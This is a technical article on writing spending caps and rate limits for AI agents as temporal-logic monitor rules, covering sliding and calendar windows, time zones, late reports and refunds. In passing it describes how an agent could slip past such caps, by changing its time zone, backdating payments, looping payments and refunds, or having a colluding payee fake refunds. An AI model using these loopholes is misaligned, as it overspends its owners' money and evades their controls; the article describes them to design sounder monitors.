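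The same difference appears with money if each dollar spent uses one token. If `buyer` has a burst size of $250 and a refill of $250 a day, or about $10.42 an hour, the bucket contains $70 after c1 and c2. By 22:00 it has $174.17, and c3 reduces it to $114.17. By 06:00 it has $197.50, so c5 would run even though it brings the 24-hour total to $330. This bucket would allow up to $500 in 24 hours, so it is a poor substitute for the $250 cap, though it may suit a service where the main goal is to smooth out demand.

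MFOTL can also express the token bucket's bound without a bucket. For each earlier call, the formula counts the calls from then until now and compares the count with `b + r * T`, where `T` is the time since that earlier call. The log must contain only the calls that ran, because the formula would also count refused calls, for which a bucket removes no tokens.

### Temporal logics that count

Small counts don't need aggregation. For example, a formula could forbid three sequence numbers `s1 < s2 < s3` that each belong to an actuation of the same device in the last six hours. A limit of 1,000 calls would need 1,001 such variables. `CNT` makes the formula much shorter, but it doesn't let the logic express anything new.

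Metric temporal logic without data variables can't use this method, because its events are simple propositions such as `actuate`, which are true or false at each position in the trace. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (Madnani, Krishna and Pandya, 2015) adds an operator that is true when a formula holds at least `n` times within a given future interval. One of its examples requires between 90 and 120 heartbeats in a minute, starting two minutes after someone gets on an exercise bicycle.

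They prove that this operator adds expressive power. For any bound on a formula's depth and constants, they construct two traces that no ordinary formula within the bound can distinguish. A formula that uses the operator to require two events between one and two time units ahead does distinguish them. Satisfiability remains decidable for finite traces, so a program can in principle check whether a set of rules contradicts itself. The running time may be enormous, because the problem is already extremely hard without counting.

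Formulas in this logic can refer only to the present and future. The six-hour rule would have to be written as a requirement that each actuation, together with any others in the next six hours, makes fewer than three. The rule would then be violated at the first of the three calls instead of the third, which is less useful for deciding whether to let a call run.

Rules in SOLOIST, a language for specifying software services, also refer to past events. *Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce* (Bianculli, Ghezzi and Krstić, 2018) describes its operators for the number of events in a window, the average and maximum number per subinterval, and the average time between paired events. If an agent makes six calls in one hour and none in the other nine, the hourly average is 0.6 and the maximum is 6, so a limit on the maximum catches the burst. Pairing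 each request with its reply gives the average response time, which service contracts often limit. None of these operators adds up amounts, so SOLOIST can express a rate limit but cannot directly express a spending cap.

The two languages also treat the edges of a window differently. The rule tested in MonPoly includes an actuation exactly six hours old, so actuations at hours 0, 3 and 6 would break it. SOLOIST excludes an event exactly as old as the window. Under the definition in Bianculli and colleagues, its counting operator is also false until the clock reaches the length of the window, whatever the count. Three actuations at hours 1, 2 and 4 would therefore not satisfy "at least three in the last six hours", and a monitor checking for that condition would miss the burst. SOLOIST also requires timestamps to strictly increase, so c1 and c2 would have to share a position, where the proposition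 `pay` can be true only once.

### Limits relative to an average

All the limits so far are fixed numbers. If an agent's normal spending is unknown, a rule could instead compare each payment with what the agent usually pays. The last three test policies of Basin and colleagues do this or something similar, using maxima, averages and counts together.

Their fourth policy requires a user's largest withdrawal in the last week to be at most twice the user's average over the last 91 days. Adapted to agents, it becomes

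`ALWAYS FORALL g, m, v. ([MAX_a c, p, a. ONCE[0,7d) pay(c, g, p, a)](m; g) AND [AVG_a c, p, a. ONCE[0,91d) pay(c, g, p, a)](v; g)) IMPLIES m <= 2 * v`

Suppose an agent makes one payment a week. Over 91 days it pays $50 twelve times and then $120. The average is $720 / 13, or about $55.38. The limit is twice the average, or $110.77, so the last payment exceeds it.

Merging equal payments doesn't change the maximum, but it can raise or lower the average. For payments of $10, $10, $10 and $100, the average is $32.50 and the $100 payment breaks the rule. If the formula drops the identifiers, the three $10 payments merge into one, the average rises to $55, and the rule allows the $100 payment. For four payments of $50 and one each of $10, $11 and $12, merging lowers the average from $33.29 to $20.75, and the monitor reports a false violation.

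The average also includes the payment being checked, which matters when there are few others. If an agent makes two payments, the larger cannot exceed twice their average, because twice the average of two payments is their sum. An agent could therefore pay $1 and then $10,000 without triggering an alarm. After two payments of equal size, a third breaks the rule only if it is more than four times as large as each of them. A new agent therefore needs a fixed cap as well.

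The fifth policy applies to all users together. The average number of withdrawals per user over 31 days must not exceed 150. For agents, the average is

`[AVG_n n, g. [CNT_c c, p, a. ONCE[0,31d) pay(c, g, p, a)](n; g)](v)`

The inner formula counts each agent's payments, and the outer one averages the counts. The outer formula keeps `g` so that two agents with the same count remain separate. An agent with no payments has no count, as explained for sums, so it doesn't enter the average. If three agents make 300, 20 and 0 payments, the average is 160, which violates the policy. If the idle agent makes a single payment, the average falls to 107 and the violation disappears. A rule like this might help detect a change in overall traffic, but it doesn't protect against one overactive agent.

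The sixth policy allows each user at most five peaks in the last 31 days. A peak is a withdrawal of at least twice the user's average over the same period. The formula first computes each user's average and then counts the peaks.

This leads to odd results when large payments are common. Suppose an agent makes eight payments of $10 and six of $100. The average is $48.57, so each $100 payment is a peak and the agent has one too many. If it makes a seventh $100 payment, the average rises to $52 and a peak has to be at least $104, so none of the payments is a peak. An agent with twelve or fewer payments in the window can't break the rule, since six peaks among twelve payments would account for the whole total and leave nothing for the other six.

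A slow rise in spending causes a similar problem in the fourth policy. Suppose the agent that pays $50 a week makes each payment 10% larger than the one before. The higher payments keep raising the average, so once all 13 payments in the window follow this pattern, the latest is only about 1.66 times the average and the rule never fires. After a year, the weekly payment is about $7,100, or 142 times the original amount, without setting off the alarm that a sudden rise to $120 would.

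One remedy is to compare recent payments with an older period. Replacing the 91-day window with `ONCE[91d,182d)` gives the average of the 13 weeks before the last 13. If payments grow by 10% a week, the latest is 5.7 times that average and easily breaks the rule. Basin and colleagues note that CQL can't select a window that lies entirely in the past, so its users would need a workaround. Even in MFOTL, the older baseline only lowers the rate at which spending can rise unnoticed. At 3% a week, the latest payment is 1.74 times the older average, so an agent could go from $50 to about $233 a week within a year without an alarm.

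## Sliding windows, calendar days and time zones

The formulas so far use sliding windows, which look back a fixed length of time from the present moment. But "$250 a day" may refer to a calendar day, which starts and ends at midnight in some time zone, or an agent's owner may want a total that resets each time they approve the agent's spending. The same payments can comply with the cap under one reading and violate it under another. MFOTL can directly express sliding windows and windows that start at an event, but calendar days need extra data in the trace because the logic only measures elapsed time.

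### The ends of a sliding window

A monitor decides whether a payment is in a sliding window by subtracting the payment's timestamp from the current one and checking whether the difference lies in the interval. Basin and colleagues define `[b, b')` as the whole numbers from `b` up to but not including `b'`. If timestamps are in days, `[0,31)` contains the differences 0 to 30, so the window covers today and the 30 calendar days before it.

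It is easy to be off by one day when writing these windows. In another example from Basin and colleagues, "during the past week" becomes `[0,8)`, which covers eight dates. In their MonPoly paper, a rule about the last 30 days has `[0,30)` in the formula but `[0,30]` in the file for the tool. The square bracket includes the endpoint, so the tool's version covers 31 dates instead of 30. Both versions give the same verdicts on the paper's log, because Alice's two $6,000 withdrawals are 20 days apart and Charlie's withdrawals of $2,000 and then $9,000 are 40 days apart. If Alice had made her second withdrawal on day 40 instead of day 30, the tool would have reported it, although the formula allows it.

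When timestamps are in seconds, a payment is rarely exactly 24 hours old, unless payments run on a schedule. Suppose `buyer` pays Acme another $90 on Tuesday at 12:00:00, exactly 24 hours after c1 and c2. With `[0,24h)`, c1 and c2 have left the window, and the total is $240. With `[0,24h]`, they still count, and the total is $420.

The round bracket suits scheduled payments better, because yesterday's payment no longer counts when today's goes out. But this only works if the scheduler is punctual. If another agent with a $250 cap pays a $150 bill at noon every day, and one day the payment goes out two seconds early, the two payments total $300 and the monitor reports a breach.

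Whether the interval includes its endpoint matters more when timestamps are coarse. The six-hour rule for devices in the previous section used whole hours. If these are rounded down, actuations at 0:00 and 6:59 get the timestamps 0 and 6, and `[0,6]` counts them together although they are almost seven hours apart. With `[0,6)`, actuations at 0:59 and 6:00 don't count together, although they are only five hours and one minute apart. For a rule meant to prevent harm, `[0,6]` is probably the better choice, since it may include actuations more than six hours apart but never misses any within six hours.

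Finer timestamps avoid most of this. MonPoly's default unit is one second, and its timestamps are often in Unix time, which counts seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. It also accepts intervals in minutes, hours and days. It has no unit for months, which vary in length, and it does not support time zones.

### A calendar day as a formula

`ONCE` can look back 24 hours, but it can't find midnight. The simplest solution is for the program that writes the log to add an event `today(k)` to every time point, where `k` is the local date. The cap for a calendar day is then

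`ALWAYS FORALL c, g, p, a, k, s. (pay(c, g, p, a) AND today(k) AND [SUM_b d, q, b. ONCE[0,25h) (pay(d, g, q, b) AND today(k))](s; g, k)) IMPLIES s <= 250`

Inside `ONCE`, `today(k)` gives the date of each payment. Because `k` is a grouping variable, the monitor computes a separate total for each agent and date. The `today(k)` outside the sum gives the present date, which selects today's total. Like `ts(t)` in Bob's total, the inner `today(k)` must stay inside the parentheses after `ONCE`, or the rule would become a sliding window of 25 hours.

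The formula looks back 25 hours because a day lasts that long when the clocks go back. With a 24-hour look-back, a payment at 00:10 on such a day would drop out of the total at 23:10, and the agent could spend that amount again before midnight. On other days, the extra hour doesn't affect the total because the formula counts only payments made on the current date.

It is safer to use Unix time for the timestamps and local time only for the date. When the clocks go back, the hour from 01:00 to 02:00 happens twice, so a log with local timestamps would jump from 01:59 back to 01:00, which MFOTL doesn't allow.

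For days in UTC, the log doesn't need a date at all. Unix time gives every day exactly 86,400 seconds, so the formula can work out the day from `ts(t)` with MonPoly's remainder operation, `MOD`. The condition

`EXISTS t. ts(t) AND k = t - (t MOD 86400)`

sets `k` to the timestamp of the last midnight in UTC and can replace `today(k)` in both places. For another time zone, the formula first has to add the zone's offset to `t`, such as minus eight hours for Los Angeles in winter. The offset changes twice a year, so the log could contain an event `offset(z)` for each change. The latest one then comes from the same pattern that finds an agent's latest spending limit:

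`(NOT EXISTS w. offset(w)) SINCE offset(z)`

This needs only two extra events a year, but the formula becomes harder to read, and a missing event shifts every midnight by an hour until someone notices.

Databases have used a similar method. *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces To Temporal Databases* describes "calendric relations" in TSQL2, a query language for data with a history. These tables connect stretches of clock time to a calendar. One example row links the first minute of Sunday, September 4th 1994 to the exact period it covers. Other tables can list seasons or Easter days, so the same approach would allow a lower cap on weekends or holidays. The calendar's creator defines these tables and nobody can update them, which is also a sensible precaution for the dates in an agent's log.

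Months work the same way. The log records the month instead of the date, and the formula looks back 745 hours, which is the length of October (31 days and one hour) in places where the clocks go back that month.

### The same payments in different time zones

In the example log, whether `buyer` has broken its $250 cap depends on how "day" is defined. The totals in the table include every `pay` event and do not subtract the refund.

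| Window | Payments | Total | $250 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours up to Tuesday 06:00 UTC | c1, c2, c3, c5 | $330 | broken |
| Monday in UTC | c1, c2, c3 | $240 | kept |
| Tuesday in UTC | c5 | $90 | kept |
| Monday in Los Angeles (UTC−8) | c1, c2, c3, c5 | $330 | broken |
| Monday in Tokyo (UTC+9) | c1, c2 | $180 | kept |
| Tuesday in Tokyo (UTC+9) | c3, c5 | $150 | kept |

In Los Angeles, the four payments happen between 4 a.m. and 10 p.m. on Monday. In UTC and in Tokyo, they fall on two calendar days, and neither day's total reaches $250.

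Daylight saving time can also change the daily totals. Berlin is one hour ahead of UTC in winter, so c3 happens there at 23:00 on Monday and the totals are $240 and $90, as in UTC. If the agent made the same calls at the same UTC times in July, c3 would happen at midnight in Berlin and count toward Tuesday, so the totals would be $180 and $150.

### Two caps around midnight

A calendar window lets an agent spend the full cap just before midnight and again just after. Suppose the cap is $250 a day, and `buyer` makes payments of $100, $100 and $50 at 23:58 and the same three payments at 00:02. It has spent $500 in four minutes, but neither day's total exceeds the cap. A monitor using a sliding window would report the first payment after midnight as a violation.

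Under a calendar rule, an agent can normally spend at most twice the cap in any 24 hours, because 24 hours fall on at most two dates. The exception is the day the clocks go forward, which lasts only 23 hours. The period from 23:45 the evening before until 00:15 the morning after lasts 23 and a half hours but falls on three dates, so the agent can spend $750.

A sliding cap keeps the total for each ordinary calendar day within the same amount, because the 24-hour window ending at the day's last payment includes all the day's earlier payments. (On a 25-hour day, $250 at 00:10 and $250 at 23:50 would both pass.) The sliding window is therefore stricter than the calendar-day cap. Like the calendar-day cap, the $250 token bucket in the previous section allowed $500 in 24 hours, but at any time of day and not just around midnight.

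Calendar windows are still useful, mainly because people can predict them. If a cap resets at midnight, an owner knows when the agent can spend again. After c5, the sliding total for `buyer` falls to $150 at noon on Tuesday, to $90 at 22:00 and to zero at 06:00 on Wednesday, which nobody could work out without a list of past payments. Calendar windows also match budgets and bank statements. The rule's total for March is the same figure as in the budget and the month's records, while the total for the 31 days up to April 15 appears in neither. With a calendar window, a daily bill that goes out two seconds early also doesn't cause a false alarm, unless it is due at midnight.

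An owner can use separate rules to keep to a budget and to limit losses. For example, they could set a monthly budget by the calendar and add a sliding 24-hour or one-hour cap to limit how much a malfunctioning agent can spend before someone notices. If only calendar days are available, halving the daily cap to $125 would keep spending in any 24-hour period within $250, except around the day when the clocks go forward. But it would also block harmless spending on the many days when the agent needs more than $125.

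### Periods in current products

Products that limit agents' spending differ in how they define the periods their limits cover. Stripe, a payment company, lets businesses issue cards with spending limits, including cards for AI agents (*Issuing for agents*). According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, all date-based intervals start at midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. in Los Angeles in winter and 5 p.m. in summer. A new card has a default limit of $500 a day if the business doesn't set one, so an agent in Los Angeles could spend $500 at 3:55 on a winter afternoon and another $500 at 4:05.

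According to Emburse's *Spending Restrictions*, a help page for company expense cards, daily budgets reset at midnight Pacific Standard Time for US accounts and at midnight UTC for EU and UK accounts. With a daily budget of $250, the payments in the example log would go over the limit on a US account but not on a European one. Pacific Standard Time is literally UTC−8 all year, so in summer the reset would come at 1 a.m. in Los Angeles, though Emburse may mean local time there.

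Emburse also describes the weekly budget as an amount that a card can't exceed in "a week or 7-day period", with a reset each Sunday. A budget that resets each Sunday and a limit on every seven-day period are different rules. A card with a $1,000 weekly budget could be used to spend $1,000 on Saturday and $1,000 on Sunday without breaking the calendar rule, but any seven-day period that includes both days would contain $2,000 of spending.

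Cloudflare's AI Gateway relays an application's calls to language model providers and can limit the cost of those calls. According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the owner chooses either a rolling (sliding) window or a fixed one. Once spending reaches the budget, the gateway by default rejects further requests until the window "resets". This fits a fixed window, but a sliding window normally has no single reset, because the budget frees up gradually as older costs drop out. Cloudflare doesn't specify a time zone for the fixed windows.

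Circle offers wallets from which agents can pay in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. The default limit is 100 USDC a month. Owners who set their own global limits must set four caps, per transaction, per day, per week and per month, and none may be larger than the next. Circle doesn't specify whether these periods slide or follow the calendar, or which time zone applies, so the owner of `buyer` couldn't tell from the documentation whether a daily cap of $250 would stop c5. Until a test or an answer from Circle settles this, it is safer to assume that an agent can spend twice the daily cap around midnight in some time zone. The weekly cap would limit how often this could happen, although a new week may start at the same midnight.

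### The time of a payment

A card payment has at least three relevant times: when the agent requests it, when the bank authorises it, and when the money moves at settlement, often days later. A rule over a time window has to use one of these, and the choice can change whether a payment near the edge of the window breaks the rule.

Settlement time is a poor basis for limiting an agent. If every payment in the example log settled two days after the request, the settled total for `buyer` on Tuesday at 06:00 would be $0, and the agent could have requested any number of payments by then. Settlement times are more useful for comparing the log with a bank statement. The request time seems best for a cap, because it reflects when the agent acted and is known before the money leaves. However, some requests never become payments.

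Before a swap or a transfer to another blockchain, the wallet may have to approve an amount that another program can take from it. Circle counts the full approved amount toward the spending cap when the agent submits the approval, and doesn't count the later transfer again. Cloudflare records the cost of a model request only after the request is complete, since the price depends on how much text the model processed. A request that starts at 23:59 and ends at 00:01 would presumably count toward the new day.

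With Stripe, spending can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total, and businesses can add tips and fees later, which may push a card over its limit. If a restaurant adds a $20 tip two days after a meal, someone has to decide whether it counts toward the day of the meal or the day it arrived. Counting it on the day of the meal gives a more accurate history, but can push a day that has already ended over its cap.

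Late reports cause the same difficulty in a log. Suppose the report of c3 arrives at 00:10 UTC on Tuesday instead of 22:00 on Monday. If the log records the arrival time, the totals for UTC days change from $240 and $90 to $180 and $150. The sliding total at 06:00 is still $330, but c3 stays in the window about two hours too long. If the log records the true time, the event is out of order. MonPoly expects log entries in time order and has a setting for whether to ignore out-of-order time points. If it ignored this one, the totals would omit c3's $60.

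One remedy is to hold back all events for a while and sort them, which delays every verdict. Another is to make the payment's date an argument of the event, as in `pay(c, g, p, a, k)`. If reports arrive at most two days late, the daily cap becomes

`ALWAYS FORALL c, g, p, a, k, s. (pay(c, g, p, a, k) AND [SUM_b d, q, b. ONCE[0,73h) pay(d, g, q, b, k)](s; g, k)) IMPLIES s <= 250`

The 73 hours are the longest possible day plus the two days of delay. When a report of a Monday payment arrives on Tuesday, the monitor rechecks Monday's total and reports a breach if the payment caused one. A sliding window is harder to correct, because the payment belongs to every window that ended in the 24 hours after it, and the monitor has already checked those.

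The agent shouldn't supply the time or date, because it could backdate a payment to the previous day, when there may still be room under the cap. If several machines write to the log, their clocks also have to agree to within a few seconds, or payments close to midnight may count toward the wrong day.

### Users and agents that change time zone

A calendar rule must also specify whether the day starts at midnight in the time zone of the user, the account, or the server running the agent. The simplest choice is one time zone for everyone, as with Stripe's UTC days, although the reset may then come in the middle of a user's afternoon. If each owner has their own time zone, the event has to be `today(g, k)`, with a separate date for each agent.

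If the time zone can change, the cap can reset early. By Monday evening in Los Angeles, `buyer` has spent $240, so c5 at 10 p.m. there would exceed the cap. But if its owner has just landed in New York and the date follows the owner, it is already 1 a.m. on Tuesday, and c5 is within the new day's cap. Traveling west makes the day longer. The offsets in use run from UTC−12 to UTC+14, so one date can last up to 50 hours for someone who keeps moving west, and the formula would have to look back that far.

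The risk is greater if the agent can choose its own time zone. Between 10:00 and 12:00 UTC, three calendar dates are in use at once. At 11:00 UTC on a Tuesday, it is 23:00 on Monday at UTC−12 and 01:00 on Wednesday at UTC+14. By changing its setting twice, the agent could spend all three days' caps, $750 in total, within minutes. The rule should therefore use a zone that only the owner can change, and a change should perhaps take effect only after the current day has ended in both the old and new zones. Sliding windows avoid the problem because they measure elapsed time, which is the same in every zone.

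### Windows since an event

A window can also start at an event. Suppose the owner of `buyer` wants to review its spending at least once every $250. The total since the last approval is

`[SUM_a c, p, a. (NOT approve(g)) SINCE pay(c, g, p, a)](s; g)`

The `SINCE` part of the body is true for each payment after which nobody has approved the agent's spending. If the owner approves on Monday at 20:00, c1 and c2 no longer count, and the total on Tuesday at 06:00 is $150.

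This formula has no time interval, so payments never become too old to count. An agent that spends a dollar a day reaches the cap after 250 days, and if the owner isn't there to approve more spending, it has to stop. As with a cap that resets at midnight, an agent can spend the full cap just before the approval and again just after, but here a person has had a chance to look at the spending before the cap resets.

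EU payment law has windows of this type. "Strong customer authentication" requires customers to prove their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip this step for small payments until the total or number of payments since the last authentication exceeds a limit.

| Type of payment | Limit for one payment | Limit since the last authentication |
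|---|---|---|
| Contactless at a point of sale (Article 11) | €50 | €150 or five payments |
| Remote, such as online (Article 16) | €30 | €100 or five payments |

The amounts are still those of the original regulation. The consolidated text of September 12, 2023 marks later amendments, and neither article has any.

The limits of €150 and €100 apply to previous payments and leave out the current one. For remote payments, with `auth(g)` marking an authenticated payment by `g`, the rule on amounts is

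`ALWAYS FORALL c, g, p, a, s. (pay(c, g, p, a) AND NOT auth(g) AND [SUM_b d, q, b. (NOT auth(g)) SINCE (pay(d, g, q, b) AND NOT auth(g))](s; g)) IMPLIES (a <= 30 AND s - a <= 100)`

The sum `s` includes the current payment, so the formula subtracts `a` before comparing. So a customer who has spent exactly €100 since the last authentication can make one more payment of €30, for a total of €130. The highest total for contactless payments is €200.

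A provider that counts payments instead can allow more. Article 16 permits a remote payment after up to five previous ones, so six payments of €30, totalling €180, can go through. The limit on the number of contactless payments doesn't include the word "previous", so the highest total is €250 if the current payment counts as one of the five and €300 if it doesn't.

The regulation joins the conditions as "(a) and (b) or (c)", without showing how to group them. If it meant "(a and b) or c", even a very large payment would be exempt as long as there had been no more than five payments. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, explains that the cumulative limit is either the amount or the number, but not both, which corresponds to "a and (b or c)". A customer can therefore go above €150 or €100 in total with fewer than five payments. Asked whether a provider may switch between the two limits from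 one payment to the next, the EBA replied that the regulation doesn't specify how providers should apply the counters.

The start of the window is not entirely clear either. For contactless amounts, the window runs "from the date of" the last authentication, while the other limits run "since" it. If "date" means the calendar date, a payment at 9 a.m. would still count toward the limit after an authentication at noon the same day. One payment provider asked the EBA which activities reset the contactless limit. Its cards keep part of the limit on the chip, for offline payments, and the rest at the provider. A rule that combined both parts would need every payment and authentication in one log.

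The regulation also has a window measured in elapsed time. A customer can look at their balance and the last 90 days of payments without strong authentication, unless more than 180 days have passed since they last authenticated that way for this purpose. Access at exactly 180 days is still allowed because the limit is "more than" 180, so the formula needs `ONCE[0,180d]` with a closing square bracket.

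The EU is revising its payment law. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new directive and regulation on October 29, 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* gives December 14, 2026 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote and expects most provisions to apply only from late 2028 or 2029, so the present thresholds will probably remain in force for some time. Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR* lists clearer exemptions from strong authentication among the changes, but no new amounts. Providers would also have to let customers set their own transaction limits.

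## Refunds, failed calls and pending calls

A payment can fail, stay pending for days, or succeed and later be refunded. The totals so far count every `pay` event as money spent and ignore the refund of c1. Whether `buyer` has broken its $250 cap depends on how the total counts each of these cases.

### The states of a payment call

A single `pay` event can't represent all this, because nobody knows the outcome when the call starts. The trace needs three kinds of event instead:

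- `request(c, g, p, a)`: agent `g` asks to pay the amount `a` to payee `p`
- `result(c, r)`: call `c` has the outcome `r`, which is "paid", "failed" or "timeout"
- `refund(d, g, c, b)`: call `d` brings back the amount `b` from payment `c`

The call identifier `c` joins them. The table shows which totals include a payment in each state. The gross total is the sum of payments before refunds, and the net total subtracts the refunds. The committed total is the sum of completed payments and all pending payments that may still complete.

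| State | What has happened | Gross | Net | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | the agent has asked, but the system hasn't sent the payment | no | no | yes |
| Pending | the payee or bank has the request but hasn't given a final answer | no | no | yes |
| Succeeded | the money has moved | yes | yes | yes |
| Failed | the payment did not go through | no | no | no |
| Outcome unknown | the caller stopped waiting for an answer | once confirmed | once confirmed | yes |
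| Refunded | the payment succeeded and the money came back | yes | only the part not returned | yes |

An unknown outcome isn't final. If someone later asks Beta about c3, the log gets a second result for that call, either "paid" or "failed".

A card payment can stay pending for weeks. When a shop authorises a payment, the bank sets the money aside, and the shop collects it later in a step called capture. According to Stripe, capture normally happens within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days. Spending controls don't apply to capture, which always succeeds for an approved payment, so a cap can only stop a card payment at authorisation.

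If the shop cancels before collecting, the bank releases the money. Bitnob's *Module 5*, training material on virtual card fraud, calls this a reversal and uses "refund" only for money that comes back after settlement. In the trace, a reversal is a late "failed" result, which removes the payment from all three totals. A refund is a separate event and leaves the gross total unchanged.

Whoever writes the log also has to check whether money is being spent or refunded. Stripe notes that many businesses send authorisation requests for refunds as well as for purchases. If a program logged every authorisation as a payment, the refund c4 would add $90 to the total for `buyer` instead of subtracting it, bringing the total to $420.

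### Gross, net and committed totals

The gross total adds up the requests of the last 24 hours that have a "paid" result:

`[SUM_a c, p, a. (ONCE[0,24h) request(c, g, p, a)) AND (ONCE[0,24h) result(c, "paid"))](s; g)`

Both intervals can be the same because a result never comes before its request. If the request is less than 24 hours old, so is the result.

The committed total includes every request that has not definitely failed:

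`[SUM_a c, p, a. (ONCE[0,24h) request(c, g, p, a)) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24h) result(c, "failed"))](s; g)`

For the net total, one could compute payments and refunds separately and subtract. As with deposits and withdrawals, the formula would then have to supply a zero for agents without refunds. It is simpler to put both into one sum, with refunds as negative amounts:

`[SUM_x d, x. ((EXISTS p. ONCE[0,24h) request(d, g, p, x)) AND (ONCE[0,24h) result(d, "paid"))) OR (EXISTS c, b. (ONCE[0,24h) refund(d, g, c, b)) AND x = 0 - b)](s; g)`

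Here `d` identifies either a payment or a refund, so their tuples never merge. If the log has a "paid" result for c3, the tuples for `buyer` at Tuesday 06:00 are (c1, 90), (c2, 90), (c3, 60), (c5, 90) and (c4, −90), and the net total is $240.

| Total at Tuesday 06:00 | c3 treated as paid | c3 treated as failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | $330 | $270 |
| Net | $240 | $180 |

Beta received the $60, so the first column is correct. But the example log records only a timeout for c3, so the gross and net formulas give the figures in the second column until someone confirms the payment. The committed total is $330 either way, unless someone wrongly records c3 as failed.

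The verdict at 06:00 is the same despite the mistake, since both gross totals are above $250 and both net totals are below it. But the mistake changes how much the agent can still spend. Suppose the agent retries Beta's $60 payment at 06:30 because the first attempt seems to have failed. Under a net cap, the logged total would then be $240 and the monitor would report nothing, although Beta would have received $120 and the actual net total would be $300.

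The committed total also matters when the agent requests c5. Before the reply arrives, the gross total is $240 even if someone has confirmed c3, while the committed total is already $330. The gross total passes $250 only after the money is spent, so a rule meant to stop c5 has to use the committed total. The committed total can subtract refunds, as the net total does.

When the outcome is uncertain, a cap should treat payments and refunds in opposite ways. A payment should count as soon as the money may have moved, but a refund should count only once the money is back. If c4 had timed out, it shouldn't have freed any room. (All this concerns refunds that the agent receives. When a customer-service agent refunds a customer, money goes out, so those refunds belong with the payments.)

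### Paying and refunding in a loop

A net cap limits how much money is gone at any moment, but not the total paid out. Suppose `buyer` pays Acme $90 and gets it back a hundred times in a day. The gross total is $9,000, but the net total never exceeds $90.

If Acme kept the last payment, the owner would lose only $90, so in one sense the net cap has worked. But someone still has to pay any card fees. AWS's *Technical deep dive* (2026) gives $0.30 as an example of the fixed fee on a card payment, which comes to $30 for a hundred payments. The net total leaves these fees out unless the log records them. The payments could also make Acme's sales look larger than they are, or help disguise where money came from.

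A payee colluding with the agent can also abuse refunds. If Acme sends `buyer` $500 and labels it a refund, the net formula above lets the agent spend $500 more. The rule should accept a refund only if the bank or payment company reports it and it belongs to an earlier payment by the same agent. Refunds for a payment should never total more than the payment itself.

### The date of a refund

The net formula counts a refund from the moment it arrives, so the refund can wrongly offset other payments after its own payment has left the window. In the example log, c1 leaves the 24-hour window at noon on Tuesday, but its refund stays until 01:00 on Wednesday. During those 13 hours, the refund offsets $90 of unrelated payments.

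| Moment | Payments in the window | Net total, refund at its own date | Net total, refund at the payment's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 06:00 | c1, c2, c3, c5: $330 | $240 | $240 |
| Tuesday 12:00 | c3, c5: $150 | $60 | $150 |
| Tuesday 22:00 | c5: $90 | $0 | $90 |
| Wednesday 01:00 | c5: $90 | $90 | $90 |

At noon on Tuesday, the net total is $60, so the agent could spend another $190 in two payments of $95 without breaking the $250 cap. It would then have made $340 of payments in less than 24 hours, none of which has been refunded.

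The excess can be much larger if several refunds arrive together. Suppose an agent with a cap of $250 per calendar day spends all of it for ten days, and the payees refund everything on the eleventh. That day's net total is −$2,500, so the agent can spend $2,750 before midnight. Its net spending over the eleven days would still be within the cap, so counting refunds on the day they arrive may be fine for a budget, but it is a bad way to limit the damage an agent can do in one day.

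Marqeta, whose platform businesses use to issue cards, describes a partial remedy in its guide *Controlling spending*. In its example, a cardholder may spend $100 a day in at most three payments. The cardholder spends $100 and gets a $50 refund, which makes $50 available again. Then a $75 refund arrives for a payment made the day before. Together the refunds would make $125 available, but Marqeta caps the available amount at the $100 limit.

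This ceiling applies to the money still available, not to the day's total. If the cardholder spends the $100, the day's payments total $200, of which only $50 has been refunded. That day's own payments then come to a net $150, which exceeds the $100 limit. The example also doesn't show whether the surplus $25 is lost or becomes available after the next payment.

A more thorough solution is to count the refund at the payment's date, so that both leave the window together. The refund part of the net formula becomes

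`EXISTS c, b. (ONCE[0,24h) refund(d, g, c, b)) AND (EXISTS q, a. ONCE[0,24h) request(c, g, q, a)) AND x = 0 - b`

The added condition requires a refund's original payment to be in the window. The net total for `buyer` at noon on Tuesday is then $150, so it can spend up to $100 more. In any 24 hours, the payments that have not been refunded by the time of the latest payment total at most $250.

The drawback is that past totals can change. At midnight UTC, the net total for Monday was $240, because the agent had made calls c1, c2 and c3 and received no refund. An hour later the refund of c1 arrived, and Monday's total fell to $150. A report printed at midnight would no longer match the log.

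A refund can also bring a past total back under the cap after the monitor has reported a breach. If Monday's payments had added up to $300, the monitor would have reported a breach that day, and the refund would then have lowered the total to $210. The breach should stay on record because the agent had paid out $300 at the time, but readers of the report need to know why the final figures show no breach.

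### Gross caps, net caps or both

A gross cap avoids the loop and the dating problem, but it penalises honest corrections. Suppose `buyer` paid the same invoice twice by mistake with c1 and c2, then noticed and got a refund. Under a gross cap of $250, c5 is still a breach because the total is $330, and the refund gives the agent no extra room.

Highnote, another card-issuing platform, uses a gross cap. According to its *Velocity controls*, neither refunds nor reversals change the cumulative amount. This is stricter than the gross total in this section, because it also counts reversed payments, which never moved any money. If a car rental company holds $200 on a card as a deposit and releases it the next day, the $200 still counts toward the month's limit.

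An owner can avoid most of these problems by using both kinds of cap. For example, `buyer` could have a net cap of $250 and a gross cap of $1,000 in 24 hours. Payment c5 would then be within both limits, at $240 net and $330 gross, and the loop of $90 payments would end after eleven rounds. The gross cap has to be well above the net cap, or it would block ordinary corrections again.

A limit on the number of payments can serve the same purpose. Marqeta restores the refunded amount to the allowance but still counts the transaction toward the usage limit. If that limit is three a day, a cardholder can make only three payments that day, even if all of them are refunded. With a per-call limit of $100 and at most ten payments in 24 hours, the gross total can't exceed $1,000.

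If only one cap is available, a gross cap seems safer for an agent that rarely needs refunds, because it works even if the refund events are wrong. A net cap suits an agent that often returns goods or cancels bookings, as long as the agent can't write the refund events itself.

### Declined payments

A declined payment spends nothing, so it doesn't belong in a spending total. It is still an attempt, and a rate limit may have to include it. This formula counts attempts:

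`[CNT_c c, p, a. ONCE[0,24h) request(c, g, p, a)](n; g)`

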